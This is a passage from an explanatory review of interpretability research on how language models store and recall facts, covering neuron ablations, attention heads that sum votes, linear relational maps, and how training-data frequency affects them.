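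The model has to combine an athlete's first and last names, because neither is enough alone. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but we can't infer from this that a Michael Duncan did. The simplest mechanism would be a set of neurons that each detect some full names and then output all the facts the model has stored about those people. If the model worked this way, the same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. The team tested this with nine facts about Michael Jordan, ablating one neuron at a time and recording the effect on each answer. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year of his NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

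So even facts about the same person rely on largely different neurons. The five MLPs also depended on each other, since cutting the connections between them hurt performance, especially cutting those from the first.

The team then considered a two-step mechanism in which early layers convert each full name into a code unrelated to the codes of similar names, and later layers match codes to sports. If the model worked purely this way, a probe could not predict the sport better than chance from the state before the matching begins. But a probe on the summed name vectors was already right about 50% of the time, against 33% by chance, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers. Accuracy jumped more between layers 4 and 5, so a partial version of the mechanism may be correct.

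The Google DeepMind team describes its attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup as mostly a failure. It found no chain of meaningful intermediate steps that the network uses for many athletes, and it argues in its post on pure memorisation that there may be none. For example, many athletes have the first name George, and the network represents this, but it hardly helps to determine their sport. The features that would determine the sport, such as being Michael Jordan, each apply to only one person.

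One neuron in layer 5 was a partial exception. Given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, it responded more to the baseball player about 89% of the time. Ablating it raised the model's average loss (a measure of prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplified a signal that earlier layers had produced, and it also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in "External links".

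This neuron fits neither of the two main accounts. Many facts share it because they have the same object. A neuron for baseball contributes to "Mike Trout plays baseball" but not to "Roger Federer plays tennis", although both are facts of the same relation. Components shared by two facts of a relation may therefore reflect their shared object rather than the relation.

### Switching off the neurons of a relation

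A stronger test of sharing is to identify components using one set of subjects, ablate them, and then query the model about other subjects. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, using the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models from 2023. They tested 12 relations, such as a company's CEO or a star's constellation, with more than 300 facts for each.

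For each relation, they set aside 50 facts. From the rest, they took the prompts that the model answered correctly and added four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each MLP neuron's output over the whole prompt and ranked the neurons by how well this average separated the two groups. They called the top 3,000 "relation-specific neurons". In the 7B model, that is about 0.36% of the MLP neurons, counting every output of the MLP's three matrices as a neuron. They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on the 50 held-out facts, whose subjects had played no part in the ranking.

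Accuracy on the new subjects fell for most relations in both models. On average over ten draws, switching off 3,000 random neurons instead made little difference. This is hard to explain if the models store each fact entirely separately, because neurons found using one set of companies wouldn't then affect questions about different companies.

But accuracy fell to zero only for the country of a landmark in the 13B model. The number of neurons that matter varied a lot across relations. Switching off 50 neurons lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50% in the 7B model, whereas accuracy on people's occupations was still around 20% with 50,000 switched off.

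A test by Liu and colleagues suggests that the 3,000 neurons back each other up, rather than each fact simply depending on its own small selection of them. The test used the 103 held-out prompts that the 7B model still answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but got wrong without the top 3,000. Switching off only the 2,000 additional neurons broke 25 of the 103, though it should have broken all of them if each fact simply depended on some of those neurons. The other 78 failed only when both groups were off.

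Common facts seem more likely to survive the ablation. Liu and colleagues measured how common each fact was by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its object in Dolma, a large open collection of text. In most relations, the facts that survived were more frequent than those that didn't. The difference was statistically significant in the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7B model (p = 0.11). Dolma is also only a stand-in for Llama-2's training data, which is not public.

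Different relations also share neurons. Of the 3,000 neurons for each relation, a person's father and a person's mother shared 2,053, but these relations also shared many subjects. A person's occupation and an athlete's playing position had almost no subjects in common but still shared 297 neurons, whereas two random sets of 3,000 would share about 11. Ablating the neurons for an athlete's sport also hurt answers about playing position, but ablating those for playing position did not hurt answers about sport. In the 7B model, however, accuracy on people's mothers rose when Liu and colleagues ablated the neurons for any one of five other relations.

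It's less clear what these neurons do. They were ranked by their average output over the whole prompt, so a neuron that recognises the words "CEO of" would score very well. Ablating it might stop the model from processing the question correctly, even if the neuron had no role in getting from NVIDIA to Jensen Huang. The neurons respond to more than English wording, since ablating them usually lowered accuracy on translated prompts too, but a neuron can recognise a question in several languages without helping to compute the answer. Ablation would also lower accuracy if the model looked up facts in a two-part-key table, because the lookup would lose its relation signal.

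### Answers that come from adding up votes

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, showed in more detail how a component can help a model recall every fact of a relation without using the subject. They studied Pythia 2.8B on 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", drawn from ten relations.

The residual stream is a sum, so Chughtai and colleagues could calculate, up to a rescaling step, how much each head and MLP adds directly to a word's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). They also split each head's contribution by which token the head read it from.

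They found that some heads, called relation heads, draw their contribution to the output almost entirely from the words of the relation. These heads raise the scores of many plausible answers. When the question was which country the Eiffel Tower is in, one of them raised England, France, Germany, Finland, Italy and many others. Subject heads read mainly from the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, often regardless of the question. One raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question was which country he was from. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the last position raise plausible answers without raising the right one more than the others.

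None of these sources dominates. Excluding a few components that work against the answer, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the model finds the answer by adding up these contributions, most of which couldn't identify it alone. The model's ranking of answers for the Eiffel Tower's country supports this. France came first, followed by Belgium, which is a country but the wrong one, and then Paris, which is the tower's city.

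A small example shows why this matters for ablation experiments. Suppose a model knows two countries and four possible answers, and its heads make these contributions to the logits when the question is about a capital:

| Contribution | Warsaw | Polish | Paris | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject heads, for Poland | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject heads, for France | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
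| Relation heads, for either country | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for Poland | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for France | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |

Facts of one relation share some components, but each fact also has its own. If we switch off the relation heads, the model says that the capital of Poland is "Polish", though it still answers "Paris" for France. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and it would fall in the same way for other countries with a pattern like Poland's, including countries left out of the search for the heads. But the relation's contribution is the same for every country, as in Nichani and colleagues' voting design, and everything that connects Poland with Warsaw is in the subject heads.

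The example also reproduces two other results from Llama-2. Accuracy doesn't fall to zero, because for some subjects the right answer still scores highest without the relation's contribution. If frequent facts tend to have stronger subject contributions, the model will still get them right more often than rare ones. Nobody has shown that Liu and colleagues' neurons work like this, but their results don't rule it out.

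Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads depend on the subject by swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts with the same relation but different subjects. For athletes' sports, performance didn't fall on average. For the countries of landmarks, the right answer's lead over the other prompt's answer shrank slightly. The heads still mattered a lot, since removing their direct contribution raised the loss on the country prompts by about 710%. The increase was only 11% for prompts about the main nutrient in a food, so relations differ in how much they rely on the heads' direct contribution.

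The division is less clear in larger models. In Pythia 6.9B, one relation head raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it read only from the words "plays the sport of". When Chughtai and colleagues blocked those words from attending to the athlete's name, the head raised the same sports for every athlete. Information about the athlete had evidently moved to those words before the head read from them. In a large model, then, a head that doesn't attend to the subject may still depend on it.

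### Shared heads during training, and what probes can read

A model's mix of shared and fact-specific components changes as it learns. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the 1,024 attention heads of OLMo-7B through 40 snapshots of its training and compared them with the finished model. For 160 facts in ten relations, they traced each predicted word back through the network and recorded which heads had contributed substantially. They then sorted the heads by how widely each one contributed.

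The number of heads with a general role, which contribute to all kinds of words, rose from 94 to 233. Heads specific to the answers of a relation increased from 8 to 78, and heads specific to the answer of a single fact from 11 to 99. Both kinds of specialised head became more common, so the model did not start with heads for single facts and gradually replace them with shared ones, or the reverse.

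The labels are loose. A head counts as relation-specific if it contributes to more than 10% of a relation's answers and has no broader role, so contributing to two of the 19 capitals in the data can be enough. The fact-specific heads were also less stable, keeping their role from one snapshot to the next 48% of the time, compared with 72% for relation-specific heads. Of the heads that were fact-specific in either the last snapshot or the finished model, only 20% were fact-specific in both, though about two thirds of the training took place between the two.

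Hakimi and colleagues found that most MLPs had general roles, but this reveals little about individual facts. They treated each layer's MLP as one component, and a component with thousands of neurons will look general even if every neuron is specialised. They also traced contributions without ablating the heads, so the counts don't show how many facts the model would fail to recall without them.

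In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) looked for relation signals in four newer models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three from the Llama 3 family and one from Qwen3. They gave each model a sentence with the subject and object blanked out and asked it to fill in the blanks. Just before the model produced the object, they recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream. They trained linear probes to identify the relation from these contributions, using five examples per relation.

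With five relations to choose from, the probes were right 90% to 91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy dropped to about 65% when the probes could use only what each head had taken from the subject's last token, so a large part of the useful signal came from other tokens. With 16 relations, results varied widely. In the 8B Llama model, the probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 99% for the constellation of a star but 40% for "part of". Relations with many possible objects were generally harder to identify.

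These probes, like those of Ravfogel and colleagues, don't show that the model uses the signal. Popovič and Färber acknowledge that their method for tracing a probe's decision back to heads and words explains the probe, not the model's computation. Since the prompt contained the full sentence, the heads may also have been carrying information about the sentence's meaning that the model doesn't use to find the object.

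### One head, many answers

Most of the shared components described so far either signal the relation or favour a particular answer. The closest thing to get_sport(x) in these studies is a subject head in layer 16 of Pythia 2.8B. Chughtai and colleagues applied the head's weights to the enriched states of several athletes and looked at which words' scores rose. These words included "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer. The weights were the same each time, so the differences came from the athletes' states.

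Google DeepMind's team used the same head to read the sport from the output of the five MLPs. Together, the two studies suggest that recall combines both accounts. Early MLPs look up facts about each athlete in a way that has no known reusable structure, and a later head reads the sport from the result for all of them. This resembles the design of those networks by Ravfogel and colleagues that store the facts in the subject vectors and share the reading step. However, subject heads often extract an attribute even when the prompt is about a different one, so the relation may only add enough to put one attribute ahead of the others. Some subject heads are also less general, such as one in layer 22 that raises the score for basketball but for no other sport.

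Shared components therefore rule out a model in which each fact has its own path from the prompt to the answer. They don't establish a shared operation, because a table with a two-part key and a sum of votes also contain parts whose removal damages recall of a whole relation. To show a shared operation, a component has to give different, correct outputs for different subjects. The head in layer 16 does so for a handful of famous athletes, too few to show that one fixed map works across a relation.

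## Does one linear map capture a relation, and is it specific to that relation?

If a model finds every country's capital in the same way, a single formula should turn the vector for any country into the vector for its capital. The simplest such formula adds the same offset to every subject:

o = s + b

Here s is the subject's vector, o is the object's vector, and b depends only on the relation. An affine map also multiplies the subject by a matrix W, which can pick out some parts of the vector and ignore others:

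o = Ws + b

The capital matrix [I 0] in the four-country example is a map of this kind, with b = 0.

### Adding a constant offset

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested offsets in Llama-2-7b. They took the offset from one pair of words, such as Athens − Greece, added it to another country, such as China, and checked whether the result was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. With the model's ordinary hidden states, this worked 47% of the time. Those states also encode information unrelated to capitals, such as spelling and grammar. They therefore multiplied each state by a matrix that brings out the word's meaning, built from the weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of earlier words. This raised accuracy to 80%. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself given five examples in its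 prompt.

A constant offset can't work for every relation. If adding b turns "possible" into "impossible", adding b again should turn "impossible" back into "possible", but that only happens if b is zero. And if b takes both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to "basketball", the two players must have the same vector, at least in the dimensions that the matrix keeps. Feucht and colleagues give shared answers as one reason the arithmetic failed on many of their other tasks. Their test only describes how the vectors for words are arranged, so it doesn't show that Llama adds an offset when someone asks it for a capital.

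### Deriving an affine map from the model

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, worked out an affine map from the model's own computation. Let s be the state at the subject's last token after some middle layer, and o the final-layer state from which the model predicts the next word. In a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", everything the network does between these two points is a function, o = F(s). It is a complicated, non-linear function, but near any one subject s₀ a straight-line approximation exists:

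F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian of F at s₀. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output number changes when the j-th input number changes slightly. Multiplying out the bracket gives an affine map with matrix J and constant F(s₀) − Js₀.

The slopes at Miles Davis may be peculiar to him, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight example subjects:

W = mean of Jᵢ, and b = mean of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

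When they computed the slopes for one example, they included the other seven and their answers in the prompt, which made the model more likely to answer in the intended way.

The averaged slopes turned out to be too shallow. In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the output really changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between two subjects as W predicted. They therefore multiplied W by a constant β, which they set once for each model (2.25 for GPT-J):

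LRE(s) = βWs + b

This is the linear relational embedding, or LRE. The name comes from an older method for representing relations as matrices. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out that the older method did not include the constant b or the factor β.

To test the map, Hernandez and colleagues applied it to subjects that were not among the eight examples. The map's faithfulness is the share of these subjects for which its top answer matches the model's. They counted only facts that the model got right, compared only the first token of each answer, and averaged the results over 24 random choices of examples.

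### How well the maps work

Across 47 relations in GPT-J, average faithfulness was 59%, and almost half of the relations scored above 60%. Scores varied widely, as these ten relations show. The last column gives the results of an editing test.

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Largest city of a country | 24 | 92% | 99% |
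| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Sport of an athlete | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Instrument of a musician | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Country of a landmark | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Mother of a person | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Father of a person | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 6% | 31% |

GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The methods did worst mostly on relations whose answers are people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these sets of answers may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

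The maps depend on subject enrichment. They did much worse when Hernandez and colleagues applied them to the subject's raw input vector instead of its middle-layer state. The maps worked about as well when the middle-layer states came from prompts that contained only the subject's name. So for relations that a linear map captures, the information the map uses is already in the subject's state before the model processes any question.

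This information can remain even when the model gives a false answer. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice (for example, that the capital of England is Oslo), then started the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The LRE, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

### Changing the subject to change the answer

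A map can imitate a model without resembling anything the model does. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also used their maps in reverse. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final states o for "trumpet" and o′ for "guitar" (from a prompt about Cat Stevens) and calculated the change to the subject that should lead from one to the other:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only W's strongest directions, because the weak ones would mostly add noise. They then replaced Miles Davis's state with s + Δs and ran the rest of the network as usual. An edit succeeded if "guitar" became the top answer. On average, 81% of edits succeeded, and edits tended to succeed more often for relations with more faithful maps (correlation 0.84).

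These edits partly achieve the swap of a single fact in a pretrained model. They show that GPT-J's later layers respond to the directions the map identifies, but the success rate doesn't measure whether other facts change too. As Hernandez and colleagues note, the edited state is in effect an approximation of the other subject's state, so the edit may have made the model's state for Miles Davis resemble its state for Cat Stevens more broadly, instead of changing only his instrument.

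### Why a lookup table can pass these tests

A two-part-key table can also produce a map that works for new subjects, so such a map doesn't prove that the model uses a shared operation. In the squaring table for four countries, each fact has a unit that adds its country signal to its relation signal and squares the total. Suppose we ask for the capital of Poland and measure the slopes there. The Cairo unit receives 1 from "capital" and nothing from "Poland", so its output is 1. Adding a small amount ε of Egypt's signal raises that output to (1 + ε)², or about 1 + 2ε. The Arabic unit initially receives neither of its signals, so the same change raises its output from 0 to only ε², which is negligible.

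The slopes at Poland therefore already link Egypt to Cairo. If we build the map from Poland alone, with β = 1, and apply it to Egypt, Cairo scores 3, Paris and Tokyo score 1, and everything else scores 0 or less. The map is right about every country in the table, although the table stores each capital separately. (A table whose units do nothing until both signals match would fail, because its slopes at Poland contain nothing about Egypt.)

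The table can also pass the editing test. Adding enough of Egypt's signal to Poland's changes the answer for the capital from Warsaw to Cairo, but it also pushes the answer for the language towards Arabic. Only a test that checks the subject's other facts would detect this second change.

Maps fitted by regression are better evidence on this point. Regression doesn't use the network's slopes, so a map that works on new subjects must rely on information about the answer in their states. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted such maps in four newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. For each of 28 relations, they fitted the maps on about three quarters of the subjects and tested them on the rest. Average faithfulness on facts the models knew was 53% to 56%. Always giving the model's most common answer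 for the relation would have scored about 20%.

### How much of the score comes from the constant

That 20% matters because a map can be faithful without using the subject. If 60 of 100 athletes play basketball, a map that outputs "basketball" for every athlete scores 60%.

Rohweder and colleagues rewrite the LRE in a form that separates the part that depends on the subject from the part that doesn't:

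LRE(s) = mean of F(sᵢ) + β × mean of [Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

The first term, which they call the anchor, is the model's average final state over the example subjects. It is the same whichever subject the map is applied to. The second term changes with the subject, and if it's too weak, the map returns much the same answer for everyone. (This form requires a slightly different constant from Hernandez and colleagues' b, because β has to multiply the Jᵢsᵢ part as well.)

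Hernandez and colleagues' results for different values of β give a rough idea of how much the constant b contributes in GPT-J. Average faithfulness was 17% at β = 0, which leaves only b, 43% at β = 1, and 59% at β = 2.25. On average, then, most of the score depends on the subject. But the constant can do much better than its 17% average on relations with only a few possible answers.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, ran into this problem when they tried the LRE method on properties of whole sentences, such as their tense and language. In two cases, the method seemed to predict the model's answers well, but those answers had little to do with the truth. When asked which language a sentence was in, for example, the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 strongly favoured "Arabic" and "Swahili". Valer and colleagues propose a score that detects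 such cases:

collapse = 1 − H(average of the answer distributions) + average of H(each answer distribution)

H is entropy on a scale from 0, when all the probability is on one answer, to 1, when it's spread evenly. If the only options are "past" and "present", a model that puts all its probability on "past" for half the sentences and on "present" for the other half scores 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A model that puts all its probability on "past" every time scores 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and a constant can reproduce its output perfectly. Gemma 2 scored 0.91 when asked whether sentences were subjective.

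The LRE can also miss existing linear structure. Valer and colleagues trained a linear probe directly on the models' answer probabilities, and for tense it predicted the answers well in both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, where the LRE failed. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes, with many more training subjects, found linear encodings of a wide range of facts. Low faithfulness for CEOs or fathers therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a linear encoding of those relations.

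### Maps that extract properties

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested whether each map is specific to its relation. They applied the map for one relation to the subjects of another and recorded how often it gave the right answer for the second relation. They did this for every pair of relations, producing a square grid with each map's score on its own relation along the diagonal. If the maps were specific, all the other cells would be close to zero.

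Christ and colleagues compare the map's answer with the true one, while Hernandez and colleagues compare it with the model's, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A map that reproduces a model's mistake counts as faithful under Hernandez and colleagues' measure but as wrong under Christ and colleagues'. This may partly explain why LREs built in the original way averaged only 41% in Christ and colleagues' experiments with GPT-J.

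For the original 47 relations, most maps did best on their own relation, but some scored above 70% on another. To investigate, Christ and colleagues assembled 79 relations, many of which shared a property such as colour, gender or country. The grid now showed blocks of interchangeable maps. One block contained the genders that people associate with occupations, university degrees and character traits, and each map in it scored about 65% on all three relations. The occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. Several relations with countries as answers formed another block. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

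Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties. On this view, a single "country of X" operation gives both the country of a landmark and the country of a dish. Some blocks had more superficial causes. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, because "biggest" and "big" start with the same letter, and the map for a theorem's mathematician worked on computer chips and their makers, because both mostly copy the subject. Not every group of relations that looked related formed a block. The maps for relations about age didn't work on one another at all.

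A map for "country of X" is still a shared operation, since it treats every landmark alike, but it isn't specific to one relation. The grid also leaves out the hardest test of specificity, which is a subject with two answers of the same kind, like Chopin's places of birth and death. Most landmarks and dishes have one obvious country, so a map that finds whatever country is associated with the subject will be right about both.

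Since many maps overlap, storing them together should take less space. In GPT-J, each map's matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million, so 47 matrices have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a small network that turns a vector for the relation into the relation's matrix. The network compresses the subject, relation and object vectors into a few dimensions each and combines them through a small three-dimensional array. With 50 dimensions for subjects and objects and 8 for relations, it has about 460,000 parameters. Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the original 47 maps.

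This result is less impressive than it sounds. Christ and colleagues trained these networks on the true answers, and the dataset has only about 11,000 facts. A network with a million parameters has around 90 per fact, so it could have memorised many of them. On new subjects from the larger set of relations, average accuracy was 42%, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer. The networks beat that baseline in 49 of the 79 relations and tied with it in 8.

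They generalised even less to new relations. When Christ and colleagues left out whole relations during training, the network produced good maps only for relations whose maps were practically interchangeable with one it had already learned. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on operations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", the network produced maps for new operations that were right 96% of the time on average. So relations can share a common structure when they are regular, but no such structure showed up for ordinary facts.

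### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

If the maps mainly read out what enrichment has put into a subject's state, we should be able to predict from the subjects alone which relations will have faithful maps. Rohweder and colleagues tested this in OLMo-3-7B, where an LRE's output matched the model's 87.5% of the time for capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers.

Their method, the entity lens, puts each subject's name in place of the brackets in the prompt "{} is known for". Like an LRE, it uses Jacobians averaged over eight example subjects, such as other countries if the subject is a country. But it drops the anchor and takes no relation or list of answers as input. It ranks all the words in the vocabulary by how strongly the subject's state favours them. They then checked how high the model's answer to a question about the subject, such as its capital, came in this ranking,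 and took the median over each relation's subjects.

Over 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness. Relations with only a few possible answers didn't explain the result, since controlling for the number of subjects per answer raised the correlation slightly, to 0.76. Controlling for how common the answer words are had a similar effect. Leaving out one type of subject at a time, such as people or countries, gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80. (How often the facts appear in the training data also predicted faithfulness, though less well.)

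The correlation was weaker in six other models, ranging from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, applying the logit lens to the subject's state predicted faithfulness better than the entity lens did, and the entity lens's correlation varied from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the neutral prompt. The faithfulness scores are probably also too high, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects on which they scored the map.

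The lens was least accurate at the extremes. Maps from landmarks to their continents were more faithful than the lens predicted, perhaps because a map can distinguish among five continents even when the answer isn't prominent. Maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs, where nearly every subject has a different answer, were less faithful than predicted.

Within a single relation, the lens did much worse. Rohweder and colleagues checked whether the lens and the LRE ranked the same facts highly, and the median correlation was only 0.24. If prominence in the subject's state explains faithfulness, we would expect a stronger correlation. They attribute the weak correlation to faults in the dataset, which Hernandez and colleagues compiled and most later studies use.

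One fault is that many answers share their first token. OLMo outputs "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the dataset's university relation, and an LRE that also outputs "University" counts as faithful. Around 60% of the distinct names of fathers and mothers share a first token with another name. Another problem is that the model may confuse an obscure subject with someone or something else. For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the top token was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work in that area. The lens associated the star "rho01 Cnc" with machining, where CNC stands for computerised numerical control.

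The most striking error affected two of the 28 relations, the birth and election years of US presidents. OLMo's tokenizer makes the space before a year a separate token, so the model and the LRE both predicted a space, and faithfulness came out at 100%. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. Without this correction, the headline correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

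### Where the relation is in the formula

The entity lens only shows a correlation, so Rohweder and colleagues also separated the maps into their terms to see which one encodes the relation. They chose 22 countries, such as Turkey and Australia, whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo names both cities correctly. This case is harder because each country has two answers of the same kind, and Christ and colleagues' grid leaves it out. They then combined the anchor from one relation with the subject term from the other, and did the same for the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were right.

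| Subject term added to the anchor | Capital (22) | Largest city (22) | Position (24) | Sport (24) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the same relation (the ordinary LRE) | 12 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| From the paired relation | 12 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| From the "is known for" prompt | 7 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

The constant for capitals produced 12 capitals with its own subject term and 12 with the subject term for largest cities. So the difference between a capital and a largest city comes mostly from the constant and little from the matrix, even though the matrix seems the natural place for get_capital(x). This resembles the voting design, in which Turkey adds votes for both Ankara and Istanbul, and the question adds the same votes for capitals whatever the country.

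The matrix does depend somewhat on the question, though. Subject terms from the neutral prompt recovered only 7 capitals and 4 largest cities, and terms from a question about currency recovered 6 and 5. Something in the matrix therefore favours cities, or perhaps places, over other facts about a country. That fits Christ and colleagues' idea of a broad property, which the constant narrows to one relation.

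Lu and colleagues asked four models about 3,000 made-up subjects in 15 relations. The models invented answers more often for relations with better-fitting maps (correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84), which is also consistent with a strong constant. For example, one model placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States. A model could produce that reply just by giving a typical answer for the relation, though cues in the name could also contribute, and they didn't test the cause.

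For capitals and sports, the evidence favours the view that the LRE is a shared readout of an enriched subject, combined with a relation signal that is the same for every subject. There is little support for a separate matrix operation for each relation. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from one model and two pairs of relations, and Rohweder and colleagues picked β after looking at results for many of the same subjects. Fathers and mothers would make a better test, because 748 people in the dataset have both and the answers are all names of people. But the maps for these relations agree with the model only about 7% of the time, which leaves very few successful predictions to analyse.

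## Does the mechanism reach rare and new entities?

You can test whether someone knows the rule for English plurals by giving them a noun they have never heard. In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an invented creature, told them it was a wug, and asked what two of them would be called. Children who answered "wugs" couldn't have memorised the word.

This test doesn't work for capitals because a made-up country such as Norland has no capital until someone supplies one, whereas a made-up verb has a correct past tense. Not naming a capital for Norland is therefore no failure, and any city the model names is a guess. To test arbitrary facts fairly, researchers can first teach the model the fact in one form, such as a sentence in a biography. They can then ask for it with a question whose form the model has learned from other subjects but never from this one.

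A per-fact association tied to the wording of the biography fails this test, because nothing links it to the question. A shared operation passes if training has put the fact into the subject's representation. A two-part-key table can also pass, because the biography adds an entry for Norland, and the question retrieves that entry if it produces the same relation signal as the biography did. To tell the shared operation from the table, we also need to know where the model has stored the new fact.

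### Words that follow a rule

Morphology, the way words change form, is the easiest place to look for a general operation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* used 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, covering word forms, word meanings and general knowledge. For each relation, the researchers built an LRE for GPT-J from eight pairs and tested it on other words.

On 14 morphological relations, the full map Ws + b gave the same answer as the model 95% of the time, and the matrix W alone did so 90% of the time. On the other relations, the full map matched the model 61% of the time and the matrix alone 40%. Adding the constant b to the subject without the matrix did not reproduce the morphological relations. By contrast, Rohweder and colleagues found that most of the difference between the capital and largest-city relations was in the constant.

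The contrast also appeared in Llama-7b. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For the typical colours of things, the scores were 19% and 70%.

Unlike a wug test, this experiment used real words. The test words were new to the map, but GPT-J had probably seen most of their plurals. The researchers also kept only pairs that the model completed correctly, and they didn't check whether editing a word's state along the map changes the model's answer. Still, the results suggest that the matrix can account for most of the transformation when a relation has a rule.

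### How often a model has to see a fact

Facts that follow no rule still vary in how often they appear in training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a relation's LRE works better when its facts are common in that data. The study used 24 factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset and the models OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J.

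OLMo's developers have published its training data in the order in which the model read it. This let Merullo and colleagues count, across about 2 trillion tokens, how often each subject appeared with its object in the same training sequence (the stretch of text that the model processes at one time). GPT-J's sequences aren't available, so for that model they counted documents containing both terms. These counts only approximate how often the training data states a fact, since a text can mention Poland and Warsaw without saying that one is the capital of the other.

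They judged each LRE mainly by whether edits based on it changed the model's answer as intended, because faithfulness can look high when a model gives the same answer for nearly every subject. Across relations and eight stages of OLMo's training, the success of the edits correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a subject and its object appeared together. It correlated less strongly with how often the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59) appeared on their own.

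There also seemed to be a frequency threshold. Edits nearly always worked for relations whose subjects and objects had appeared together more than about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It didn't matter much when in training a relation passed the threshold. If it had done so within the first 41 billion tokens, it very likely had a good map by then.

This is hard to explain if a model stores each fact entirely separately. Repetition would then strengthen each link, but there would be no reason for the links to fit a single map. It makes more sense if repetition builds up a fact in the subject's representation, where a common step can read it. A two-part-key table remains possible, because it can also pass the editing test.

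The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't show at what frequency the map starts working for a particular entity. For example, a relation between countries can average well above 1,000 even if some of the countries hardly ever appear. Relations with common facts may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to frequency, such as the number of possible answers.

Merullo and colleagues' main exception is the relation between a star and its constellation. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and edits worked 44% of the time. Yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of the stars when given five examples in the prompt. The model may look up rare facts individually, in a way that no single linear map can imitate. Alternatively, it could get some answers from the star's name alone, because some names contain an abbreviation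 of the constellation, as "rho01 Cnc" does for Cancer.

A usable map can exist before the model is good at answering the question. Earlier in training, edits to the country a food comes from worked 65% of the time, when the model got only 42% of these questions right.

### Teaching a model about invented people

The two-step test requires control over all the training text about its subjects. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, got this control by inventing 100,000 people and training small language models only on their biographies. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's date and city of birth, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They drew the details at random, so a person's name gave no hint of where they were born. The only exception was the place of work, which the employer determined.

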